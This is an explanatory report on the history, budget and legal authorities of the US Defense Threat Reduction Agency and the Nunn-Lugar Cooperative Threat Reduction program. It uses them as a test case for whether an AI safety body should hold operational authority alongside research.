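# The Defense Threat Reduction Agency and Nunn-Lugar: joining research with fieldwork, and whether AI safety needs the same

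## What are the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Nunn-Lugar program?

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that deals with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, together called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). It funds research on how to detect, survive and destroy these weapons. It also does fieldwork, which means work on actual weapons, materials or sites. Its staff inspect them, help guard them and oversee their destruction. The best-known fieldwork is the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program, through which the United States helps consenting countries secure or destroy WMD and related materials. The program is also called Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators behind the 1991 law that created it. DTRA, which now runs the program, was founded in 1998.

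### The Soviet arsenal and the Nunn-Lugar Act

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev and held him under house arrest for three days. The coup failed, but it made the end of the Soviet Union look close, which was alarming because of the country's weapons. According to *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020), a history and review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and tens of thousands of metric tons of chemical agents. It also had a huge complex for developing and producing biological weapons. The nuclear weapons were in four republics that were about to become separate countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. As the economy failed, thousands of weapons experts went unpaid for months at a time, and governments that wanted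 such weapons, including Iran's and North Korea's, might well have hired them.

Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was in Moscow at the time of the coup. He came home convinced that the Soviet empire was finished and that both countries now had an enormous security problem. With Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House, he proposed a bill to provide humanitarian aid and help with the nuclear danger. They withdrew it after polls showed that Americans opposed sending direct aid to the Soviet Union and some senators told Nunn that they could not justify a vote for the bill in a one-minute sound bite.

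For the second attempt, Nunn turned to Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana with a long interest in foreign affairs. Both already belonged to a circle that had worked on the subject for years, mostly outside government. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, was at its center. David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who became Carnegie's president in 1982, had helped organize a 1978 meeting of American and Soviet scientists on preventing crises. At Carnegie he hired Jane Wales, an arms control specialist, and together they started a program called Avoiding Nuclear War. It paid for research and for joint study groups of American and Soviet scholars. One group met twice a year, once in each country. Hamburg also brought members of Congress together with the experts. By 1991, Hamburg, Nunn, Lugar, William Perry of Stanford University and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution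 were meeting regularly as a steering committee on the spread of WMD.

*Soviet Nuclear Fission* was the most important study in the autumn of 1991. Ashton Carter, a physicist who had moved into security policy, and his co-authors described where the Soviet nuclear weapons and materials were and examined who would control them if the state broke apart. On 21 November, Nunn and Lugar gathered a group of senators for breakfast, where Carter presented the findings. Four senior Soviet figures who visited the United States that autumn also helped persuade senators. By the end of the month, the Senate had passed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act by 86 votes to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed the act on 12 December, making $400 million available.

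The group's members had not foreseen the Soviet collapse. After a meeting with Gorbachev in 1988, Hamburg told him that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century, then asked Nunn whether he had been carried away. Nunn agreed with the direction but thought the date, if anything, a little optimistic. The Cold War ended most of a decade sooner than that. But in 1991 the members knew one another and the subject, and two of them could move a bill through the Senate. The research behind Nunn-Lugar was policy research, done by scholars with foundation money, and quite different from the technical work on weapons that DTRA funds today.

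Congress gave the program three objectives: to help the former Soviet states destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons; to help them transport, store, disable and safeguard weapons in connection with that destruction; and to establish verifiable safeguards against proliferation, the spread of such weapons to others. Nuclear weapons came first. Much of the early help was equipment: containers for fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in the core of a nuclear weapon), emergency gear for moving warheads out of Belarus, and machinery for taking missiles apart. In 1992 the mission grew to include missiles and their launchers, some conventional weapons, the conversion of arms factories, contacts between the two militaries, and the weapons scientists, whose knowledge could not be physically secured.

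The biological weapons scientists' case shows why the program settled on cooperation. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Trilateral Agreement, agreeing to confirm through negotiation and inspection that the Soviet biological weapons program had ended. The Soviet program had consisted of three military laboratories and some 18 laboratories and factories under Biopreparat, its nominally civilian arm. By the time the agreement's team arrived in 1994, the Russian defense ministry had stopped funding the work and staff were no longer receiving their salaries. That year the International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow. The United States and other governments used it to pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research, under terms that kept the Russian government from taking a share of the money.

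The National Academies conclude that this kind of contact between scientists reduced the risk of proliferation where political negotiations and inspections had failed. The biological branch of CTR was the study's only sponsor, so the conclusion deserves a little caution. Still, it fits what happened in 1994, when an inspection team found people who needed wages, which inspections could not provide.

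Congress later allowed the department to spend CTR money outside the former Soviet Union. The first such project destroyed a chemical weapons stockpile in Albania at the Albanian government's request.

### From the Manhattan Project to the 1998 merger

A Pentagon program office ran CTR until 1998, when DTRA took it over. DTRA traces its history to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 split that organization in two. The civilian half became the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of today's Department of Energy. The military half became the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, whose staff maintained, stored, guarded and transported the weapons in military hands, trained troops in nuclear operations and supported nuclear tests.

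This military organization became the Defense Atomic Support Agency in 1959, the Defense Nuclear Agency in 1971 and the Defense Special Weapons Agency in 1996. By then it specialized in weapons effects, meaning how the blast, heat and radiation of a nuclear explosion and the force of an advanced conventional weapon affect structures, equipment and people.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's inspectors came from the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Department of Defense formed in 1988 to handle the American side of inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty in 1987, agreeing to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles and to let each other verify it. The On-Site Inspection Agency's staff visited Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones, from headquarters at Dulles airport outside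 Washington.

In November 1997 Secretary of Defense William Cohen launched the Defense Reform Initiative, a plan for reorganizing the Pentagon. One of its measures was to combine these bodies, and DTRA came into being on 1 October 1998. DTRA's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) names two agencies and two programs as the core of the merger:

| Body | What it brought | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
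| Defense Special Weapons Agency | Knowledge of weapons effects, with a line of descent from the Manhattan Project | Mainly research |
| On-Site Inspection Agency | Treaty inspectors and escorts | Fieldwork |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction program | The Nunn-Lugar projects in the former Soviet states | Fieldwork |
| Chemical-Biological Defense Program, science and technology component | Research on defense against chemical and biological weapons | Research |

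AllGov's *Defense Threat Reduction Agency*, a profile on a site that tracks federal agencies, lists a fifth body, the Defense Technology Security Administration. That office managed the Pentagon's review of export licenses for munitions and for technologies with both civilian and military uses. According to DTRA's history, DTRA's director also ran the office for a time, and it eventually went back to the Pentagon. It seems fairer to call it a separate office that shared a director with DTRA than a lasting part of the agency.

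According to DTRA, the merger was meant to focus the separate bodies on terrorism, counterproliferation and nuclear surety, which means keeping America's own nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. AllGov lists Cohen's aims as information sharing and efficiency. Information sharing comes close to the idea that researchers and field teams do better work side by side, but it is a weaker claim, and a reorganization meant only to save effort could have looked much the same.

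At least some people in the weapons-effects agency, the research-heavy half of the future DTRA, were already doing Nunn-Lugar fieldwork two years before the merger. Hunter Lutinski joined the Defense Nuclear Agency as a project officer in 1996 and worked from the start on CTR projects with Russia, according to his DTRA biography (2026). Over the next six years, the projects included building a store for up to 50 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium. Comparing the years before October 1998 with the years after it is therefore not enough to measure what the merger achieved.

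The agency has continued to take on work since then. In 2016 it absorbed the Pentagon's organization for defeating improvised bombs, after Congress told the Defense Department to move that organization into a military service or an existing defense agency.

### The agency today

DTRA has two formal roles. As a defense agency it runs programs for the whole department, such as treaty support and training for partner countries; as a combat support agency it has a legal duty to support military commanders in operations, and it develops and supplies tools and expertise for them. It has roughly 1,400 civilian and 800 military staff, most of them at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, and a budget of about $2 billion a year. In fiscal year 2025 it had nine directorates, and DTRA lists research and development, on-site inspection and CTR under three separate ones, so the research and the fieldwork share a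 director without sharing an office. On 1 October 2025 the agency reorganized along the lines of a military headquarters, with "J-codes", the numbered labels that joint military staffs use for their sections. The research arm kept its name: DTRA's *Research & Development (RD) Directorate* (2025), a fact sheet with figures updated in January 2026, puts it at 392 military and civilian staff. They handle more than 1,100 requests a year for technical reachback, a standing service through which people in the field put questions to specialists at home. The top of the agency has been less settled. Major General Lyle Drew of the Air Force was still acting director in June 2026, when DTRA (2026) reported on a speech he gave to university researchers, and by August Lutinski, the former project officer, had the job. A more recent listing gives the director as Andrew Walter, apparently the Pentagon official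 who, in the Department of War's profile *Drew Walter*, already has management responsibility for DTRA. (The Department of War is the Department of Defense under the name it received by executive order in 2025.)

An AI safety body is a government organization that studies and tests advanced AI for serious risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The question for AI is whether such a body would also need its own operational authority, meaning the legal power and money to act on a dangerous object or site. DTRA is a useful test case because it has done both research and fieldwork since 1998, but it can support the argument for giving an AI safety body this authority only if combining the two improved the work.

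## How is the money divided between research and fieldwork?

Congress funds DTRA through several appropriations, not a single sum that the agency can divide between research and fieldwork. Each appropriation is for a stated purpose, and federal law forbids spending it on anything else. Each also has a deadline for committing the money, usually by signing a contract, after which the agency has five more years to pay the bills.

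Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) money pays for science and for building and testing new equipment, and DTRA has two years to commit it. Operation and maintenance money covers running costs such as civilian salaries, travel, rent and contractors, and most of it lapses after one year. Procurement money buys finished equipment and normally lasts three years. The CTR program has its own account within the operating part of the defense budget, and its money lasts longer than ordinary operating money. The Office of Management and Budget (2026), the White House office that releases appropriated money to agencies, lists the 2026 CTR money as available from fiscal 2026 through fiscal 2028 (October 2025 to September 2028). Three years makes sense for projects that cannot start until another government agrees.

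### What each side receives

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from two Department of War exhibits published with the president's 2027 budget, *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026) and *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The percentages are rounded shares of each year's total.

| | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance | 839.3 (46%) | 684.4 (42%) | 637.5 (39%) |
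| Operation and maintenance, cyber | 52.7 (3%) | 68.9 (4%) | 73.5 (4%) |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | 296.1 (16%) | 282.8 (17%) | 221.3 (13%) |
| Research and development | 637.8 (35%) | 582.4 (36%) | 709.8 (43%) |
| Total | 1,826.0 | 1,618.4 | 1,642.2 |

The totals are below the roughly $2 billion a year usually given for the agency. They leave out procurement, the pay of DTRA's military staff (which the armed services cover), and the chemical and biological defense research that DTRA manages for another program. DTRA received a clean audit opinion for fiscal 2025, its second in a row, while the Defense Department as a whole has never had one.

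Research takes between 35% and 43% of the money in the table. CTR, the only row that is more or less all fieldwork, takes between 13% and 17%. The rest is a mixture of fieldwork and other spending. The main operating line, for example, pays for treaty inspectors, but also for headquarters, computers and the agency's data and AI office.

The drop in operating money between 2025 and 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the 2025 column shows what the agency ended up with, while the 2026 column shows what Congress granted at the outset. Fiscal 2025 was also unusual because, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it was the first year the military spent entirely under a continuing resolution, the stopgap law Congress uses when it has not passed a regular budget.

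For 2027, the administration requested 22% more for DTRA's research than in 2026, 22% less for CTR and 7% less for the main operating line. The research increase looks small beside the rest of the department, whose regular research request rose by about 51%. The cuts look more deliberate because the department's regular operating request rose by 14%. The administration also requested very large one-time sums on top of the regular budget, but none for DTRA.

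The Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) attributes the CTR cut to the 2026 defense strategy and a wish for allies to carry more of the burden. The same request would cut the department's total security cooperation budget, which includes CTR, by 17%.

Congress had not settled 2027 defense spending by late November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee sent its defense bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), to the full House on 26 June. According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, the bill gives CTR $221 million, which is what the administration requested and $61.5 million less than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its 2027 funding bills on 16 November. A week later, *Appropriations Update* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm Brumidi Group, described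 defense spending as still under negotiation. The 2027 column therefore shows proposed amounts, although the House committee has accepted the one for CTR.

The 2027 cut would continue a long decline. Congress gave the CTR account $500.5 million for fiscal 2014, so the 2027 request is 56% lower in nominal terms. Consumer prices rose by about 36% between 2014 and 2025, making the 2014 budget worth about $680 million in 2025 dollars. The 2027 request is about 67% below that, and inflation since 2025 makes the real fall somewhat larger. Even the $282.8 million that Congress granted for 2026 is about 58% below the 2014 level when adjusted in the same way. Russia's departure explains part of the decline. The account's only budget heading is still "FSU Threat Reduction", for the former Soviet Union, although the program has worked well beyond that region for years.

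### From basic research to a working system

The Pentagon sorts research money by how close the work is to a usable product. In the R-1 exhibit DTRA's share looks like this, again in millions of dollars:

| Stage | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 14.9 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Applied research | 166.4 | 149.4 | 157.3 |
| Advanced technology development | 400.0 | 374.5 | 509.2 |
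| Advanced component development and prototypes | 7.3 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| System development and demonstration | 23.7 | 24.4 | 16.7 |
| Management support | 25.5 | 14.7 | none |
| Operational system development | none | none | 4.1 |

Basic research is done to gain knowledge, without a particular product in mind. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) describe two alliances of universities through which DTRA spends most of its basic research money. Johns Hopkins University leads the one that studies materials in extreme environments. Its plans for 2025 included experiments in which lasers and X-rays blast material off the surface of a target, so that researchers can measure the shock and predict what a nuclear explosion would do. The United States has not set off a nuclear weapon since 1992, so researchers have to rely on small experiments and computer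 models instead of tests. The other alliance studies how radiation interacts with matter, and its work includes cheap ways to find out how vulnerable a computer chip is to radiation.

Members of Congress sometimes help choose this work directly. In 2024 they added $7 million for the materials alliance, equal to about half of the $14.4 million that DTRA was otherwise spending on basic research.

Applied research turns such knowledge into new materials, devices and methods. One applied project develops the computer models behind DTRA's technical reachback service. Military commands, other defense agencies and foreign partners also use these models. The project is probably the most direct link in the budget between research money and field teams, but it is fairly small. DTRA requested $16.7 million for it in 2026, compared with the $38.2 million it had in 2024. The largest applied project, at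 $99.2 million in the 2026 request, covers detecting nuclear material, tracing the source of a nuclear explosion, and protecting people and equipment from one.

Advanced technology development makes up 72% of the 2027 research request. An older budget document, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, defines it as developing and testing parts that could go into a prototype. The listed uses include finding and destroying weapons, as well as treaty verification and nonproliferation, which are the work of DTRA's field teams. The reachback modeling project continues into this stage under the same name, and DTRA requested $63.6 million for it here in 2026, nearly four times as much as for the applied work. DTRA requested a further $4.2 million under the next stage, component development and prototypes, for an information system named Catapult, so a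 single project can draw on three stages of the research budget, each with its own line.

System development and demonstration funding pays for bringing a complete system close to service. One example is the Mission Assurance Risk Management System, which received $9.6 million in 2026 and has no money in the 2027 request. The other budget line at this stage includes modeling and simulation tools, mainly for nuclear threats, according to *Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction Systems Development*, a page from HigherGov, a company that compiles government budget data. Once a system works, the money to buy it in quantity or keep it running has to come from outside the research budget.

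Only about 2% of the 2027 research request is for basic, open-ended research, and 22% is for applied research. Nearly all the rest pays for work on things that someone could eventually use.

### Chemical and biological defense

The research table has a large gap because the money for the science and technology that DTRA manages for the Chemical and Biological Defense Program is not in DTRA's own budget lines. The program develops protection for troops, such as detectors, protective gear and medical countermeasures. It has its own volume in the 2026 research budget, while DTRA shares one with a dozen other organizations. The program also has its own entry in the procurement books, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026).

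DTRA's staff choose and oversee research projects funded with money that Congress granted to a different program. Research is therefore a bigger part of the agency's work than the 35% to 43% in the first table. DTRA's director can influence how the chemical and biological research is done, but has much less say over the amount.

### One director, separate accounts

The Department of War's security cooperation document lists all $221.3 million of DTRA's 2027 CTR request under operation and maintenance, and none under research or procurement. DTRA's research money is in a separate appropriation with its own deadline. Research and Nunn-Lugar fieldwork have the same director but no common fund, so any benefit from joining them has to come through planning, shared staff and the exchange of information.

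These labels describe the kind of money and don't always match the work. Cooperation with foreign scientists can involve a good deal of research even when operating money pays for it. But a CTR manager who needs a new kind of detector cannot hire a laboratory to invent one. The research directorate would have to take on the job and pay for it from its own appropriation.

The director's best chance to shift money comes before the budget goes to Congress. While preparing the 2026 request, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency moved some applied research money into operations, partly to fund its data and AI office and partly to keep running computer systems it had finished developing. It also moved money out of nuclear research for what it described only as higher-priority needs. The total for applied research was $18.9 million below the earlier plan, partly because of government-wide savings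 on travel and consultants. If research and operations had been in separate agencies, someone higher up in the Pentagon would have had to approve the same shift.

Once Congress has passed the budget, money is much harder to move. Moving it from one appropriation to another takes special authority from Congress, and the larger moves usually need its committees' approval. Moves within one appropriation are easier but can be tiny. In 2024, applied research lost $177,000 and basic research gained the same amount. In its report on the 2026 defense bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2025) defined the basic unit of the budget as the single line for research and procurement, but as the whole account for operation and maintenance. That suggests closer control over research, but DTRA still has some room to move money because one line holds all of its advanced technology development. If a field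 team reports a problem that fits an existing project, the research directorate can start on it quickly.

A problem that needs a new budget line takes far longer. If a team had found one in the summer of 2026, the earliest regular chance to fund it would have been the 2028 budget, because the administration had already published its 2027 request in April. The money would have arrived in October 2027 at best, and even that date is optimistic, since Congress had still not passed the 2027 budget almost two months into that fiscal year.

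Because the two budgets are separate, an emergency in the field cannot use up the research money halfway through the year, and research overruns cannot take money meant for securing weapons. The separation also lets the administration and Congress cut one budget while expanding the other, as the 2027 request would. Sharing an agency with a growing research program has not protected CTR's budget.

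The CTR account has a single line, for operations. Congress could have put research and fieldwork in one account, as it does with care, research and procurement in the military's medical program, now called the Combat and Operational Medicine Program. That program's regular 2027 request includes about $19 billion for care and running costs, $1 billion for research and $367 million for equipment. Congress normally sets an amount and a deadline for each part, so managers cannot move money freely between them. But hospitals and medical research still go to Congress as one program, so a committee that cuts one can see the other on the same page.

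## What gives the agency the right to act on another country's weapons?

DTRA needs legal authority for its fieldwork because the weapons usually belong to other governments. That authority can come from three sources. In CTR projects, the owner of the weapons consents. In arms control inspections, a treaty gives each country the right to check certain weapons and sites in the other. In combat support, DTRA's staff help American commanders carry out military orders without seeking the owner's consent.

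Under CTR, the agency can act on another country's weapons only if Congress permits it to spend the money and the country that owns them agrees. If a government does not want its missiles cut up, CTR gives the agency no legal power to force it.

### What the CTR statute allows

The program's main legal basis is now the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Act, rather than the 1991 Nunn-Lugar Act. Congress passed the newer act in December 2014 as part of Public Law 113-291. It repealed more than a dozen older provisions and gathered the rules in chapter 48 of Title 50 of the US Code. The Department of War cites this act as the source of its authority, although the text still refers to the secretary of defense.

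The program may do only what its chapter of the U.S. Code lists. Under the section titled *Authority to carry out Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, the department may "facilitate" the elimination, safe transport and safe storage of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their parts and their delivery vehicles. It may also help secure dangerous radiological material, work to stop weapons, materials, technology and expertise from spreading, and pay for contacts between militaries that advance the program. The biological work includes detecting and reporting outbreaks of dangerous diseases, including natural ones, that could affect American or allied forces.

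The department can provide equipment, goods and services, but it has no authority to fund a project directly. For example, it can deliver a machine for dismantling missiles or hire a contractor to run it, but it can't give a foreign ministry the money to do the work itself.

Congress has also banned spending CTR money on peacekeeping, housing, environmental restoration, job retraining or converting arms factories to civilian production. The ban extends to eliminating conventional weapons and their delivery vehicles, except vehicles that could reasonably be adapted to carry WMD. The mission in 1992 included factory conversion and some conventional weapons, so the program is now narrower in these respects, though it has spread to more countries.

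The approvals depend on where the project is and how urgent it is:

| Situation | Who decides | Who else must agree | Notice to Congress | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet states other than Russia | Secretary of defense | Nobody | 15 days before committing money | Must be a permitted activity |
| Other countries | Secretary of defense | Secretary of state | 15 days before committing money | Must finish within five years; the department must be the most capable federal body for the job |
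| Urgent threat in a governed area | Secretary of defense | Secretaries of state and energy | Seven days before first committing money | 15% of the year's CTR money |
| Urgent threat in an ungoverned area | President | Nobody, but the secretary of state must determine that the area has no effective government | When first committing money | The same 15% |

Before work can start in a new country outside the former Soviet Union, the secretary of defense must also determine that the project would either help resolve a critical emerging threat or take advantage of an opportunity to achieve long-standing nonproliferation goals. The second option is so broad that the requirement probably rules out few serious projects.

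The notice periods give members of Congress time to object, but the department does not have to wait for their approval. Congress lengthened the ordinary period from 15 days to 45 in December 2016, then changed it back a year later.

For urgent work, the U.S. Code's *Authority for urgent threat reduction activities* lets the department spend up to 15% of a year's CTR money, about $42 million for 2026, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". In a governed area, the secretary must first determine that other laws would unnecessarily impede the work. The exemption can speed up a purchase or get around a spending restriction. It doesn't change the rights of the country where the weapons are, because Congress can set aside only American laws.

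The rule for ungoverned areas comes closest to allowing action without an owner's consent, since no effective government exists to give it. An armed group holding a chemical store might still object, and the statute provides the president with money for the project but no force to carry it out.

The department can also move CTR money between purposes, though not to banned ones, or exceed the amount Congress authorized for one of them. According to the U.S. Code's *Use of funds for unspecified purposes or for increased amounts*, the secretary must first determine that the national interest requires it, explain why to the defense committees and wait 15 days.

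The department may also accept money from a foreign government, an international organization or any other person or body it considers appropriate, if the secretary of state agrees. The money goes into a separate Treasury fund, and the department can spend it without a new appropriation, a small exception to the rule that DTRA can spend only what Congress grants. The department must notify Congress within 30 days of receiving the money, wait another 15 days before committing any, and return whatever it has not committed or spent after three years.

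If the department expects to contribute more than $50 million to a project in the former Soviet states that involves dismantlement, destruction, storage or construction, it must also appoint an on-site manager from the federal workforce. The manager agrees a list of critical steps with the partner governments and must suspend American participation if another participant misses one, unless the secretary orders work to resume. This suspension is the statute's main remedy when a partner fails to keep its promises.

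The U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction* sets special rules for Russia and China. The department cannot spend CTR money from any fiscal year after 2015 in Russia unless a law specifically authorizes the work. In China, it must commit the money in half-yearly installments and report to Congress before each one. The reports must cover, among other things, whether China has taken steps to arrest Li Fangwei, who was indicted in New York in 2014 and whose "proliferation activities" the statute calls for China to disrupt.

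### What the owner signs

American law can let officials spend money in Russia, but it can't let them into a Russian missile base or protect them in a Russian court. Those permissions came from an umbrella agreement, a treaty-level agreement in which the partner accepts CTR work and grants legal protections to the people who do it. The United States and Russia signed theirs in Washington on 17 June 1992. The text, reprinted as the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), has 14 articles. (SSD stands for "Safe, Secure Dismantlement".)

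The two governments started particular projects through separate implementing agreements, which described the activities, their order and the access that Americans would have. If one of these conflicted with the umbrella agreement, the umbrella agreement prevailed. This saved the negotiators from arguing about lawsuits and taxes again for each new project. The umbrella agreement's 1992 terms, as amended, also governed a later agreement on protecting nuclear material, which the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) reprints.

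**Liability.** Russia agreed not to sue the United States, its personnel or its contractors if the work damaged Russian state property or killed or injured Russian personnel. Russia was also responsible for third-party claims over what the Americans did on duty. The clause did not cover contract disputes or protect Russian citizens or permanent residents from being sued. Without these terms, a company might well have refused to handle rocket fuel or fissile material in a country whose courts it did not know.

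The Americans and their contractors paid no Russian taxes on the work or on what they bought in Russia for the program. They could also bring equipment in and take it out without licenses, customs duties or inspections. Without the exemptions from taxes and duties, part of the money for destroying weapons would have gone to the Russian treasury.

US government employees received the same privileges and immunities as an embassy's administrative and technical staff under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, so Russia could not arrest or prosecute them. This clause covered only employees, while the liability and tax clauses also covered contractors.

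Russia needed written American consent to use the aid for any purpose other than the agreed one, or to transfer it to anyone outside the two governments and their agents. It also had to protect the aid from seizure. The United States could ask to examine how Russia was using any of the aid, on site "if possible", and could inspect the related records until three years after the agreement ended.

The audit clause was the closest the agreement came to a power of inspection, and it was fairly weak. The two sides had to agree on procedures, and the words "if possible" gave Russia room to refuse a visit. The clause also covered American aid, not Russian weapons, so an auditor could ask what had happened to a storage container but had no right under it to count the warheads in the next building.

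Under a 1992 implementing agreement on chemical weapons, which the two countries circulated at the Conference on Disarmament, the United States was not responsible for ensuring that Russia used the aid properly. Congress, however, requires the Defense Department to account for the aid in an annual CTR report, including the location and condition of equipment, and to judge whether partners used it as intended. That requirement ends in January 2030.

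The agreement was to last seven years, and either side could end it on 90 days' notice. But Russia's promises on liability, tax, immunity, and the use and protection of aid would continue indefinitely. The American commitment was much weaker, because everything the United States did depended on Congress providing the money.

### Why owners agreed

These are lopsided terms for a nuclear power to accept. In *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations*, Koch attributes Russia's agreement in 1992 to several things that happened at once. Koch, a former US official, warns that her account of Russian decisions is speculative, but it matches the circumstances of the time.

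Russia could not afford to keep, guard or destroy its huge stockpiles. Both Russia and the United States wanted Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear warheads on their territory and send them to Russia for dismantling. Both governments also worried about the unpaid weapons experts. The August 1991 coup had recently shown the danger to the weapons themselves, because the plotters seized Gorbachev's means of controlling them, as a Russia Matters piece on the agreement recounts.

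The timing also helped, because the presidents were about to hold their first summit and needed agreements to sign there. The new Russian state had few laws or precedents on taxing foreign aid or giving immunity to foreign officials, while the American negotiators could copy terms from defense agreements with other countries.

The agreement was due to expire in 1999, and by then Russia had laws and precedents of its own. The Americans expected to extend it with a simple exchange of notes, but Russia asked for significant changes to the clauses on tax, liability, audits and immunity, some of which now conflicted with Russian law. The United States refused, partly because officials expected Congress to punish the program if they accepted weaker protections.

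In mid-May the Pentagon told its contractors that all CTR work in Russia would shut down on 17 June unless the two sides signed an extension. According to Koch, the negotiators told the Russians that this was just the 30-day notice the contracts required, not a threat. It probably still put effective pressure on them. The program had spent $436 million on projects in Russia in its first three fiscal years and $866.5 million in the three years up to 1999, and some of that money went straight to Russian shipyards for dismantling submarines. The ministries that benefited worked together to overcome resistance in the rest of the government.

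In late May, Russia's negotiators proposed applying the extension provisionally until their parliament ratified it, so that work could continue under the old terms without an immediate conflict with Russian law. The two sides signed a protocol running to June 2006 on 15 and 16 June, one day before the deadline, according to the Acronym Institute's *Extension of CTR Programme* (1999). The United States accepted a few limits that it regarded as clarifications. For example, immunity would cover only government personnel, and only official American aircraft and ships would be exempt from customs inspections.

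The agreement's breadth seems to have made it harder to abandon. Koch points out that letting it lapse would have stopped missile elimination, chemical weapons destruction and warhead security at the same time, so several ministries had a reason to save it. Even so, Russia refused to repeat the liability terms in other agreements. The umbrella agreement expired on 17 June 2013, three days after the two countries signed a replacement, which the White House described in *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013).

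The United States therefore had to keep earning consent to CTR. That consent depended on the weapons' owner needing the money or wanting the result, and a government could withdraw it if its finances recovered or its policy changed, as Russia eventually did.

### What inspectors may see under a treaty

A treaty also starts with consent, but the country gives it in advance. Once the treaty is in force, the country would breach it by refusing a proper inspection merely because the visit has become inconvenient.

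The governments that negotiate the treaty decide which sites inspectors can visit, how often, with how many people, and what they may look at. DTRA gives technical advice on such agreements, then trains and runs the inspection teams. It also escorts foreign inspectors around American sites, where it makes sure they see what the treaty entitles them to see and protects the rest.

The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows how narrow the right can be. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at places that held only non-deployed systems, such as storage sites. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The treaty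 did not let inspectors remove or disable a weapon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections*, DTRA's director said before the first visits that there would be fewer inspections than under earlier treaties, because the teams already knew the Russian systems and New START had merged several types of inspection.

The agency no longer has this right. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, and a critic of the treaty told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States was no longer getting notifications, demonstrations or on-site inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the two arsenals and no active negotiations on new ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The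 End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification. Accepting that offer would therefore not have restored DTRA's inspections.

Some treaty work continues. DTRA reported the following for fiscal 2025:

- It carried out work under the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement, which keeps Russia's old plutonium-producing reactors shut and accounts for plutonium oxide that Russia has made. This appears to be the main surviving inspection arrangement between the two countries. DTRA lists inspections, escorts and practice missions together without numbers, so it is hard to tell how often its staff actually went to Russia.
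- It both carried out and hosted inspections of conventional forces, under arrangements meant to build confidence in Europe and Eurasia.
- It escorted international inspectors at American chemical sites. The United States has destroyed its whole declared chemical stockpile, and DTRA expected the last of the related waste in Kentucky and Alabama to be gone by the end of fiscal 2026. Inspections of two defense sites that handle the most tightly controlled chemicals were due to continue.
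- It supported visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to American facilities.

Much of this work now consists of escorting foreign inspectors in the United States. DTRA also runs 32 American stations in a global network that monitors for nuclear explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. The United States also receives data from the network's other 274 stations and laboratories, and this monitoring does not require anyone to enter a weapons site.

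A treaty right is stronger than CTR's case-by-case consent, but inspectors cannot enforce it either. If a host blocks them, they can report it, and governments then decide how to respond. After Russia's suspension, American inspectors had no way to resume their inspections.

### Acting under military orders

Only DTRA's combat support role involves compulsion. In that role, the president and the secretary of defense give the orders, and military commanders carry them out with DTRA's help. The agency's engineers study underground bunkers, test weapons against such targets and help planners decide which weapon to use and how. After American aircraft bombed Iran's underground nuclear sites in June 2025, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called DTRA "the world's leading expert on deeply buried underground targets".

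Iran had not consented, and no treaty gave the United States a right to destroy the sites. Any legal authority for the attack lay with the president, and DTRA's expertise gave the agency no power to order one. Its duty to help commanders also does not let it decide on its own that a foreign laboratory is too dangerous and send a team to close it.

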